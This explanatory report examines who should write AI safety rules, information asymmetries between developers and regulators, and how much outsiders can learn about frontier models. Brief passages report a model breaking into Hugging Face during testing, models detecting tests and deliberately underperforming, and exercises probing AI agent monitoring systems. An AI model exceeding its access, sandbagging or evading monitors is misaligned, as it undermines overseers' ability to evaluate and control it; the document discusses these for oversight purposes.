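# Who should write AI safety rules: industry self-regulation, public oversight and multi-stakeholder bodies

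## Who writes safety rules for AI, and in what ways?

AI safety rules set out how companies should build, test, secure and release AI systems to prevent serious harm. Much of the recent effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and their developers, the companies that train and release them. Potential harms include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report incidents by a deadline, or accept a third-party audit, in which an outside organisation checks the company's claims or practices.

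Companies, public authorities and mixed bodies all write such rules. Under self-regulation, an industry or company writes and enforces rules for itself. Under co-regulation, industry helps to write or apply rules that a public authority approves or enforces. The line between them is less sharp than the words suggest. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, reviewed Western AI governance as it stood in 2025 and found that, apart from two EU laws on online platforms, every approach left companies to identify and manage the risks of their own products. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University; Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a developer with a stake in the outcome.)

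### The stages of rule-making

Making a rule work involves four tasks. Someone drafts the text. Someone adopts it, which makes it a requirement for particular companies, as when a legislature passes a statute or a company announces a policy. Someone reads documents or tests models to check whether companies comply. Someone punishes breaches, for example with a fine or a ban from the market. One actor can do all four tasks, but usually several share them. A company or industry that leads one task need not control the others.

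Private groups can write detailed safety standards while public agencies keep control, as in aviation software. RTCA, a private nonprofit association, wrote the standard for such software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way to meet federal safety regulations. The agency still decides whether to certify the aircraft. By contrast, legislators wrote the duties in the EU's AI Act for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, but most providers will certify their own compliance. For many of these systems, the rules will not apply until December 2027.

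In the EU, public authorities check general-purpose models and penalize violations. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

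A public body can also help draft rules without imposing them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, announced in October 2026 that it would work with developers on technical best practice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute adds that it does not seek to mandate requirements. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models by agreement with developers. The British post refers instead to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is probably the same body, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

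### From company policy to statute

Under industry self-regulation, AI developers publish their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dates the practice to September 2023 and counts twelve companies that have published a framework. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, judged Anthropic's framework, which includes commitments to third-party audits, to be among the more detailed. The institute also found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not make clear who has the authority to decide.

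A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to, often jointly with other companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The White House also announced joint promises by companies in 2023 and 2026.

Companies can also set up a standing body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to pool expertise and "support industry standards" (The Star, *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*, 2023). A self-regulatory organisation goes further by setting and enforcing rules for its members, who usually fund it. It is a private body, but often has a public supervisor. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, is the usual model, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a similar body for AI.

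Other arrangements bring in people from outside the industry. Companies, civil society groups and academics write guidance or rules together in multi-stakeholder bodies such as the Partnership on AI. A public authority can convene a similar group to write a code of practice, as the EU did for general-purpose models. The most public arrangement is a statute, such as the EU's AI Act.

| Arrangement | Example | Who drafts | Who adopts | Who checks | Who punishes |
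|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Anthropic's safety framework | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and outside auditors | No one, unless a statute makes the framework binding |
| Joint promise | Seoul commitments | Companies and governments | Each company that signs | Mostly the company itself | No one |
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Each member | Mostly the member itself | No one |
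| Multi-stakeholder body | Partnership on AI | Companies, civil society and academics | Any organisation that chooses to | Mostly the organisation itself | No one |
| Publicly convened code | EU code of practice | Independent experts, with companies, academics and civil society | The Commission approves it; companies choose whether to sign | The AI Office | The Commission, for breaches of the AI Act |
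| Statute | EU AI Act | The Commission, with amendments by Parliament and member states | Parliament and member states | The AI Office and national authorities | The Commission and national authorities |

Only the code and the statute come with a legal penalty, and the code borrows its penalty from the statute.

### Principles, standards, codes and laws

A principle names a value, such as fairness, transparency or safety, without stating how to meet it. Many texts set out principles of this kind. Hadfield and Clark cite a count of 634 AI governance programmes as of 2019 that governments could not directly enforce, about 95% of them from the previous five years. Most of these texts are abstract and overlap heavily.

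Ideally, a technical standard turns a goal into something a tester can verify. Under Canada's toy rules, for example, a soft toy fails if its outer fabric, at an angle of 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of contact with a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nothing comparable exists for a "robust" or "explainable" AI model. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but the business chooses the objectives and how to measure them. Work on a standard for frontier risks began only recently. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part in June 2026.

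In EU law, a "code of practice" is a document that sets out one accepted way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies may decline to sign it, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the Act. The code serves as a stopgap until harmonised standards are ready. The Commission requests these technical standards from private European standards bodies, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

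A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it. The AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Voluntary texts can also become law, and Wong warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that governments may lock in priorities that served companies first by converting industry's rules into legislation. If that is right, how a voluntary text is drafted matters well before anyone can enforce it.

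### The case for industry drafting

The companies that build frontier models have much of the practical knowledge of how to make them safe. Their staff fine-tune models on human feedback and run red teams, groups that try to provoke harmful behaviour. A legislator who wants to require robustness has to know what measurable performance counts as robust. Hadfield and Clark call the lack of such detail a technical deficit, and they find it in both the EU and the US. The EU's AI Act and the main US risk management framework require or encourage companies to assess risks of harm, but neither specifies how to measure those risks or what level is acceptable.

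The second part of the argument is about speed. Gavoor writes, in a passage that City Journal quotes, that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline." *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) describes a slow, factional US Congress and agencies that have lost leverage because the Supreme Court has largely ended the courts' deference to their readings of statutes. Presidential policy can fill the gap, but the next president can reverse it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Europe kept to its plan but took more than three years to get from the proposal to a law in force. ChatGPT appeared during that time, so legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models.

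Gavoor argues that credible self-regulation can be in a company's economic interest, partly because it weakens the case for stricter rules from outside. He does not ask anyone to rely on companies' goodwill, and he wants transparent procedures and due process to make self-regulation credible. He sees antitrust law as the main limit, since competitors who write rules together may also restrain competition.

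China's rules for generative AI suggest that public authorities can act quickly and set precise requirements. The rules took effect in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, and a state-authorised standards body then turned them into numerical tests. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how these tests affect the quality and cost of the systems. They add that China's party-state can monitor and intervene in companies in ways that Western governments cannot, so the approach may not work elsewhere.

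### The case for public drafting

Whoever writes a safety rule also decides how much risk people must live with, and for whose benefit. Knowing how a model works is not enough to make that decision. Hadfield and Clark use the term "democratic deficit" for handing such trade-offs to private actors who do not answer to voters.

They argue from the history of private standards bodies, which grew up around screw threads, steel rails and telegraph parts, where the public had little at stake beyond a well-functioning market. Even the safety standards for steam boilers, which the private Franklin Institute developed in 1836, raised no political question, because everyone wanted to prevent boiler explosions on riverboats. AI standards, by contrast, cover matters on which people disagree. For example, a 2021 ISO report offers statistical measures of bias, but elsewhere in the economy regulators, judges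 and juries, who are ultimately accountable to the public, decide what counts as discrimination.

Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public usually has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards and could not share them. They doubt that more open procedures would be enough, because a standards body that included more groups would still be private. That objection applies to multi-stakeholder bodies too. Wong points out that policy takes longer partly because democratic procedure makes lawmakers hear a wide range of views, so some of the delay that industry complains of is a necessary part of oversight.

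Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help anyone build a biological weapon, but people disagree about which test result should stop a release, for how long, and who should bear the losses if the alarm proves false. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) shows that the developers themselves are split. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a release. Google wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects review before release and warns that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. These companies have comparable technical knowledge and still reach opposite conclusions, which suggests that expertise alone will not settle the matter, though it does not follow that officials could write the tests.

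Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which governments would set the outcomes that AI systems must achieve and license private regulators to pursue them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators' results.

### Timeline, 2016 to December 2026

- September 2016: Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI.
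- May 2019: The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopts its AI Principles.
- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- July 2023: The White House announces voluntary commitments by leading developers. Four companies create the Frontier Model Forum.
- September 2023: The first safety frameworks appear.
- October and November 2023: President Biden issues his executive order on AI. Britain sets up its AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute.
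- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds the Biden order.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
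- July 2026: Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposes a US-led standards body, the subject of Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. OpenAI confirms that its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models take effect.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI announces that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
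- 24 September 2026: The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch the body without government oversight.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, as reported by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- 2 December 2026: The start date for an added AI Act ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

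## How does a developer's private knowledge distort the rules?

A developer knows things about its models that a public authority cannot look up, such as how they behaved in tests before release and what it would cost to make them safer. Economists call this an information asymmetry. They worked out much of the theory for utilities such as electricity and water companies, which usually understand their own costs better than the officials who set their prices. The theory helps explain why rules based on a developer's own account can be too weak, and what it takes to get an honest account.

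### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, distinguish hidden knowledge from hidden action. A company has hidden knowledge when it knows a fact about its situation that the regulator does not. A hidden action is something the company does that the regulator cannot observe, and their example is how diligently managers work to reduce costs. An AI developer has hidden knowledge of what its model can do, for instance whether it can help design a pathogen, and of what it would cost to prevent that. How carefully the developer tests the model is a hidden action.

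Hidden knowledge and hidden action need different remedies. A regulator needs the company to report truthfully to address the first and to make enough effort to address the second, since an honest report is of little use if the company barely looked. In practice, the two problems are hard to separate. When a developer reports that it found no dangerous abilities, the model may be harmless or the tests may have been weak, and the report can read the same in both cases.

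Both problems are worse for models used only inside a company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use leaves none of the traces a public release does, such as user reports, outside research and press coverage. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let internal systems write code or launch training runs. Regulators cannot reliably find out which of these systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Other dangerous industries face much closer inspection. US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing starts.

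### The price of an honest report

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) studied how to regulate a company whose costs the regulator does not know. The regulator sets a price and a subsidy based on the cost the company reports, choosing them so that the company never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting. A company with low costs could claim high costs to get more generous terms, so the regulator has to leave it at least as much profit as it would make by lying. Economists call this profit an information rent because the company earns it purely by knowing something the regulator does not.

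Armstrong and Sappington set out a simple version with two possible costs per unit. The low-cost company's rent equals the gap between the two costs multiplied by the quantity that a high-cost company would sell. The regulator can therefore shrink the rent by making the high-cost company sell less, which it does by setting that company's price above its cost:

price = c + [φ / (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × Δ

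Here c is the high cost, Δ is the gap between the two costs, and φ is the probability that the company has low costs. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the value the regulator puts on a dollar of company profit relative to a dollar of consumer benefit. The mark-up grows as low-cost companies become more likely and as the regulator cares less about profits. A low-cost company charges exactly its cost. The regulator knowingly makes the customers of an honest high-cost company worse off so that a low-cost company has less reason to lie about its costs.

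Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the approach in 1986 to companies that can reduce their costs through effort that the regulator cannot see. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Tirole's 2014 economics prize, they proposed letting the company choose from a menu of contracts. A company whose costs are high and hard to change picks a contract that reimburses much of them. A company that can easily cut costs picks one with less reimbursement and a higher price for its services, which gives it a strong reason to cut them. Because each company chooses the contract that benefits it most, its choice shows the regulator which kind of company it is.

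These schemes rely on payments, whereas a typical AI safety law imposes duties and fines. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, reworked Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator who can neither pay nor tax the company. Under certain conditions, the best policy is a price cap. Companies with higher costs all charge the capped price, and in some cases the best cap is so low that those with the highest costs would shut down. Safety effort is not a price, so the result does not apply directly to AI safety rules, but it suggests that even a crude-looking uniform rule can be sensible when the regulator lacks the company's private information.

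### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator orders a developer to make a safety effort of s, and the regulator can observe whether it does. The net social value of this effort is 10s − s²/2 − cs. The first two terms are the benefit to the public, which grows more slowly as effort increases, and cs is the cost, which the developer bears. The cost per unit of effort, c, is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and only the developer knows which.

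A regulator who knew c would set s = 10 − c, the point at which more effort stops adding value. It would require 8 from a low-cost developer and 4 from a high-cost one, producing social values of 32 and 8, an average of 20.

A regulator who cannot tell low-cost developers from high-cost ones can set one standard for all. The average cost is 4, so the best single standard is 6. This standard is too lax for the low-cost developers and too strict for the high-cost ones, and the average value falls to 18.

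If the regulator instead asks each developer for its cost and believes the answer, a low-cost developer that tells the truth must make an effort of 8, which costs it 16. If it claims high costs, it must make an effort of only 4, which costs it 8. Both types therefore claim high costs, so s is 4 for everyone and the average value drops to 16.

| What the regulator does | Effort if costs are low | Effort if costs are high | Average social value |
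|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each developer's cost | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Sets one standard for all | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Believes the companies' reports | 4 | 4 | 16 |

So the regulator does worse by believing the reports than by ignoring them. With these formulas, that is true for any mix of the two types, though the difference can be tiny. If only one developer in ten had low costs, a single standard would yield 9.68 and believing the reports would yield 9.60. But to set the single standard, the regulator needs a fair estimate of the average cost, and if it gets that estimate from the industry, it may end up requiring 4 anyway.

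The regulator could pay low-cost developers 8 to admit their costs, a payment called an information rent. It could reduce this rent by raising the requirement for high-cost developers from 4 to 5. Lying would then save a low-cost developer only 6, but the value of a high-cost developer's effort would fall from 8 to 7.5. The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model faces the same kind of trade-off when it distorts the high-cost company's price.

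The alternative is to punish lies. A low-cost developer saves 8 by lying, so it will tell the truth only if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is at least 8. If the regulator catches one lie in five, the fine must be 40, which is two and a half times what honest compliance would cost. If the law capped the fine at 20, the regulator would have to catch two lies in five. The regulator can save work by checking only the developers that claim high costs, since nobody gains by falsely claiming low ones. Baron and Besanko found a similar pattern in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), where the regulator audits companies that report high costs and orders a refund if the costs turn out to be lower.

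Hidden action is harder to deter than false cost reports. Suppose the regulator cannot observe s either, so a developer can skip the work. A low-cost developer saves 16 by doing so, and a high-cost one saves 24. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine must be 120 to deter both from skipping it, three times the fine that deters false cost reports. The example leaves out the developer's own gains from safety, such as customers' trust, which would lower all these fines.

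Armstrong and Sappington acknowledge that the theory of optimal regulation assumes a regulator who knows exactly how its knowledge is limited. The regulator in the example knows both possible costs, the probability of each and the social value of safety. No AI regulator knows all of this, so the example shows which way private knowledge pushes a rule but gives little indication of how far.

### How regulators get companies to talk

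*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) examines how US regulators obtain facts that companies would rather keep to themselves. Legal power to demand documents is of limited help because the regulator has to know what to ask for, companies seldom volunteer more, and it is hard to prove that an answer is incomplete.

US law, for example, requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency their studies of toxic substances. When the agency offered an amnesty, companies handed over 11,000 old studies they had not disclosed. At the time, courts could fine them up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Some companies said the rules had been unclear, but the threat of large fines had evidently not been enough to make them disclose the studies while the agency was unlikely to discover what was missing.

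Making approval depend on disclosure has a different weakness, because it rewards companies for favourable information. Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex. By the time the company withdrew it, about fifty people in the United States had reportedly died from it.

Companies also have a longer-term reason to keep quiet. Once a regulator learns what a company can do, it can design and justify stricter requirements. Economists call a version of this the ratchet effect. A company that does well under one contract can expect tougher terms in the next, so it does less than it could. In the worked example, a developer that admits to a cost of 2 even once can expect a requirement of 8 from then on.

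Coglianese and colleagues describe silence as something an industry has to maintain collectively, and illustrate this with a game between two companies, A and B. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the silent one gets 0. If both talk, each gets 6. Neither gains by talking as long as it expects the other to stay silent, so silence can last. Now suppose B would get 11 by talking alone, perhaps because the resulting rule would hurt A more. B is then better off talking whatever A does. A can foresee this, so it talks too and gets 4 instead of 0.

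The regulator must find a company like B or create one through rewards and penalties. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays tried to stay united against a ban on CFCs, the propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson, which used CFCs in only a small fraction of its products and had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, announced that it would stop using them. This showed the government that a ban was feasible. Employees can also reveal what the industry knows, and the industry may punish anyone who does. A former executive at a large retailer told the researchers that after his company cooperated with regulators, competitors sometimes tried to delay its new construction.

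This approach looks promising for AI developers, since Anthropic, Google and Meta already disagree publicly about how the government should regulate them. A developer with cheap safety methods might well reveal their cost if a strict rule would burden its rivals more. But it would also have a motive to recommend whatever it already does, and a regulator that relied on one such source could gradually be captured, so that regulation serves the industry instead of the public.

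Coglianese and colleagues compare six tactics for getting information from companies: making approvals depend on disclosure, compulsory reporting, rewards, voluntary requests, formal proceedings such as hearings, and informal contact. They rate only informal contact highly both for finding companies that are willing to talk and for giving others a reason to. A phone call takes little effort, and rivals need never learn who talked. Formal hearings do poorly because companies use them to say what they want the regulator to hear. The researchers conclude that regulators need some secrecy, which is in tension with demands for more openness about AI. They respond to the worry about regulatory capture by noting that companies will supply flattering information whether or not the talks are public. That is a fair point about information, but regulators may still give companies favours in return.

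A regulator also has to judge whether what a developer tells it is true. When the FDA set out to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, its laboratory ran hundreds of tests for added nicotine and found nothing useful. David Kessler, who led the agency, recalled that "when the company gave us answers, we had no way to challenge them." The agency got better evidence from former employees and from patent applications in which companies had boasted of their control over nicotine levels. An AI developer may likewise praise a model's abilities to customers and play them down to a regulator, so the regulator could check the developer's claims against its sales material.

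Regulators can also check companies' claims against each other. If one company reports low compliance costs and similar companies report high ones, Coglianese and colleagues would trust the low figure more, because companies benefit from claiming high costs. Regulators lose this check if the industry agrees on its submission in advance.

### Would companies disclose without being asked?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that companies may voluntarily disclose even unflattering facts, because people read silence as bad news. For example, ten developers might each have a model with a different safety score from 1 to 10, which they can prove. If all stay silent, the public assumes the average, 5.5, so every developer with a score of 6 or more gains by publishing. The public then assumes an average of 3 for the rest, so those with a 4 or a 5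 publish too. This continues until only the developer with a score of 1 is silent, and the public can infer its score.

The same reasoning applies to the worked example, where a high-cost developer pays 36 under the single standard of 6. If the developer can prove its cost, the regulator lowers the requirement to 4 and the developer pays 24, so it discloses its cost. The regulator infers that any developer that stays silent has low costs, and requires 8 from it. This way, the regulator achieves the full value of 20 without fining anyone.

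Suspicion of silence puts some pressure on AI companies to disclose what they know, since a developer that publishes nothing about a major model can expect awkward questions. If that pressure were enough, companies could largely write their own disclosure rules. But it is reliable only when others can verify the company's claims, disclosure places little burden on the company, and the audience knows the company has something to disclose. These conditions often don't hold for AI.

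A developer's claim that its costs are high proves nothing if a developer with low costs could make the same claim just as convincingly. Safety claims are also hard to verify, because a summary of test results does not let readers repeat the tests. Kwon and Casper examined two state laws as they stood in January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. Both require developers to give the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but neither requires the underlying evaluation data or provides for independent verification.

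Outsiders also struggle to interpret a company's silence. Coglianese and colleagues note that a company that discloses nothing may be uncooperative or may have nothing to disclose. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let officials request code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But Kwon and Casper observe that officials would first have to know which companies to investigate. The next section discusses measurements of how much outsiders can find out about particular developers.

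**Trade secrets.** A developer with a good safety record may still keep quiet because the evidence would help its competitors. In the worked example, a high-cost developer saves 12 by proving its cost. If publishing the proof would cost it more than 12 in lost secrets, it stays silent as well, the regulator can infer nothing from silence, and the average value goes back to 18. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest audits, because an auditor can assess the risks without making the technology public. Developers could also disclose the evidence confidentially to a regulator, since US freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. Either way, the public has to trust the auditor or regulator instead of the developer. Trade secrets are therefore a better reason for limiting what a developer publishes than for refusing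 all outside checks.

A document showing that a developer knew of a danger may later help someone sue it. Smokers' lawsuits brought out the tobacco industry's internal documents, which the FDA then used as well. The amnesty for chemical companies worked by removing such a penalty. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a broader trade in which developers could opt in to oversight by government-licensed private bodies and, in return, the law would protect them from liability when customers misuse their models. This might make developers more willing to open their files, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful. The trade therefore depends on whether the private bodies can observe how much care a developer takes, which is the hidden action problem again.

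**Some facts are unknown even to the developer.** Ball writes that researchers do not fully, and arguably not even mostly, understand how AI systems work. They cannot reliably predict a model's outputs or make sure that its objectives match those of its users. A developer may therefore fail to report a danger because it has not found it. Coglianese and colleagues remark that companies may also choose not to look for information that would create pressure for costly changes. A rule that only requires developers to report known dangers rewards those that test least. The rule has to specify which tests to run and how thoroughly, but most of the people best placed to write that specification work for the developers.

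## How much can outsiders find out about a large model and its developer?

Even the developers of a frontier model don't know some facts about it, such as exactly how it computes its answers and what it will do in a new setting. The company keeps other facts to itself, such as what data went into the model, what unreleased models exist, how staff use them and which tests went badly. It may also share facts in confidence with an evaluator or a government agency, which can't then make them public.

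A law can force a company to disclose what it knows, but some facts are unknown even to the company and can be found only through research and testing. When a company shares information in confidence, the public has to decide how much to trust those who saw it.

### Testing the model

The simplest way to study a model is to send it questions and read the answers. One working demonstration is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but it is much harder to prove that a model lacks one. Poor results may mean that the model cannot do the task, that the evaluator gave it bad instructions or too few tools, or that the model detected the test and deliberately performed below its ability.

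Even a test with no failures can only put a likely upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in a proportion p of cases, the chance that n independent questions reveal no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. After 1,000 questions without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that answers ten million questions a day would fail 30,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million questions without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones, but attackers deliberately ask unusual questions.

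An evaluator's findings also depend on which version of the model they get. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it reveals more about the safeguards than the underlying abilities. To find out what a thief or a careless employee could do with the model, the evaluator needs the "helpful-only" version, which only the developer can supply.

Evaluators can learn more if they have the model's weights. They can retrain the model on examples of a task, which sometimes brings out abilities that they had not found by questioning it. They can also record the numbers the model computes while answering and look for patterns associated with behaviours such as deception or recognising a test. Researchers have found many such patterns and can change a model's behaviour by altering some of them. But they cannot list a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, and a pattern associated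 with deception in one setting may mean something else in another.

### Looking inside the company

Testing a model can't show whether the company left a bad result out of its report, or how much of its research it has handed to AI. To find out, an evaluator has to read the company's records and talk to its staff. METR did some of this in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer that was trying to game the review. The company chooses which files to hand over, and staff can be mistaken or guarded, so an evaluator needs some way to check the files against what staff say.

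Evaluators can also test the controls around a model. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In one, a METR employee tried to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. In both exercises, the testers found new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have found by questioning a public chatbot.

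### What companies publish

Most people have only the information that companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, measures how much they publish. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. One indicator is whether the developer tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results when it releases the model.

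The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. The researchers gathered the information for six others, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then respond.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM and two smaller companies that also sell mainly to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Seven of the best-known developers, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 36.

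| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |

The averages rose and then fell sharply, but they are not directly comparable because the method changed each time. In 2024 the researchers invited companies to disclose unpublished information, and companies did so for about 17 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators and made others harder to satisfy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says readers should keep this change in mind.

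Still, the new indicators cannot fully explain the lower scores. They applied to every company, yet Amazon lost only two points while Meta fell from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies' reduced willingness to take part may be the clearest sign of a decline in transparency. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

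Companies reveal least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and what effects that use has. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies that publish their models' weights are not always open about the rest. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish the weights of their flagship models but still scored in the bottom half.

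Companies tend to publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, so a high score may partly reflect answers the model saw in training. The same gap makes it hard to tell whether a model is good at refusing dangerous requests in general or only those in a well-known test.

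IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM is not competing to build the most powerful model, and its business customers may insist on this kind of information. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If so, companies that disclose to avoid embarrassment will give the public only a modest amount of information.

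### Models that never leave the company

The index covers flagship models. Outsiders know much less about models that a company uses only internally, and the law may not help them find out more. Kwon and Casper explain that a regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding information from it. With an internal model, whether the law applies can depend on how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and how staff use it, so the regulator needs these facts before it can demand them.

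The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bar a developer from deploying its models if it refuses officials' requests for information. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore ignore its duties for years while using a powerful model internally, and officials might never find out unless an employee told them or the company released the model.

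New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so officials know which companies to question but not which internal models those companies have. California has no register. Both states require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that term. In the EU, the detailed report on a model is due when the company puts the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework.

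Internal models also change constantly, and the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

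Officials hardly need a register to find companies as prominent as OpenAI or Anthropic, but they have to know that a particular model exists before they can ask for it. Requiring companies to list all internal models above a certain size would help, though officials would still rely on each company to make its list complete.

### What governments see before release

In Britain and the United States, government testers get early access to models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. That November, it and its British counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried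 to defeat its safeguards.

Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer decides which version the testers get and how long they have. The testers cannot insist on seeing training data or internal models, and they cannot delay a release because of what they find. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can evaluate a model without the developer's consent.

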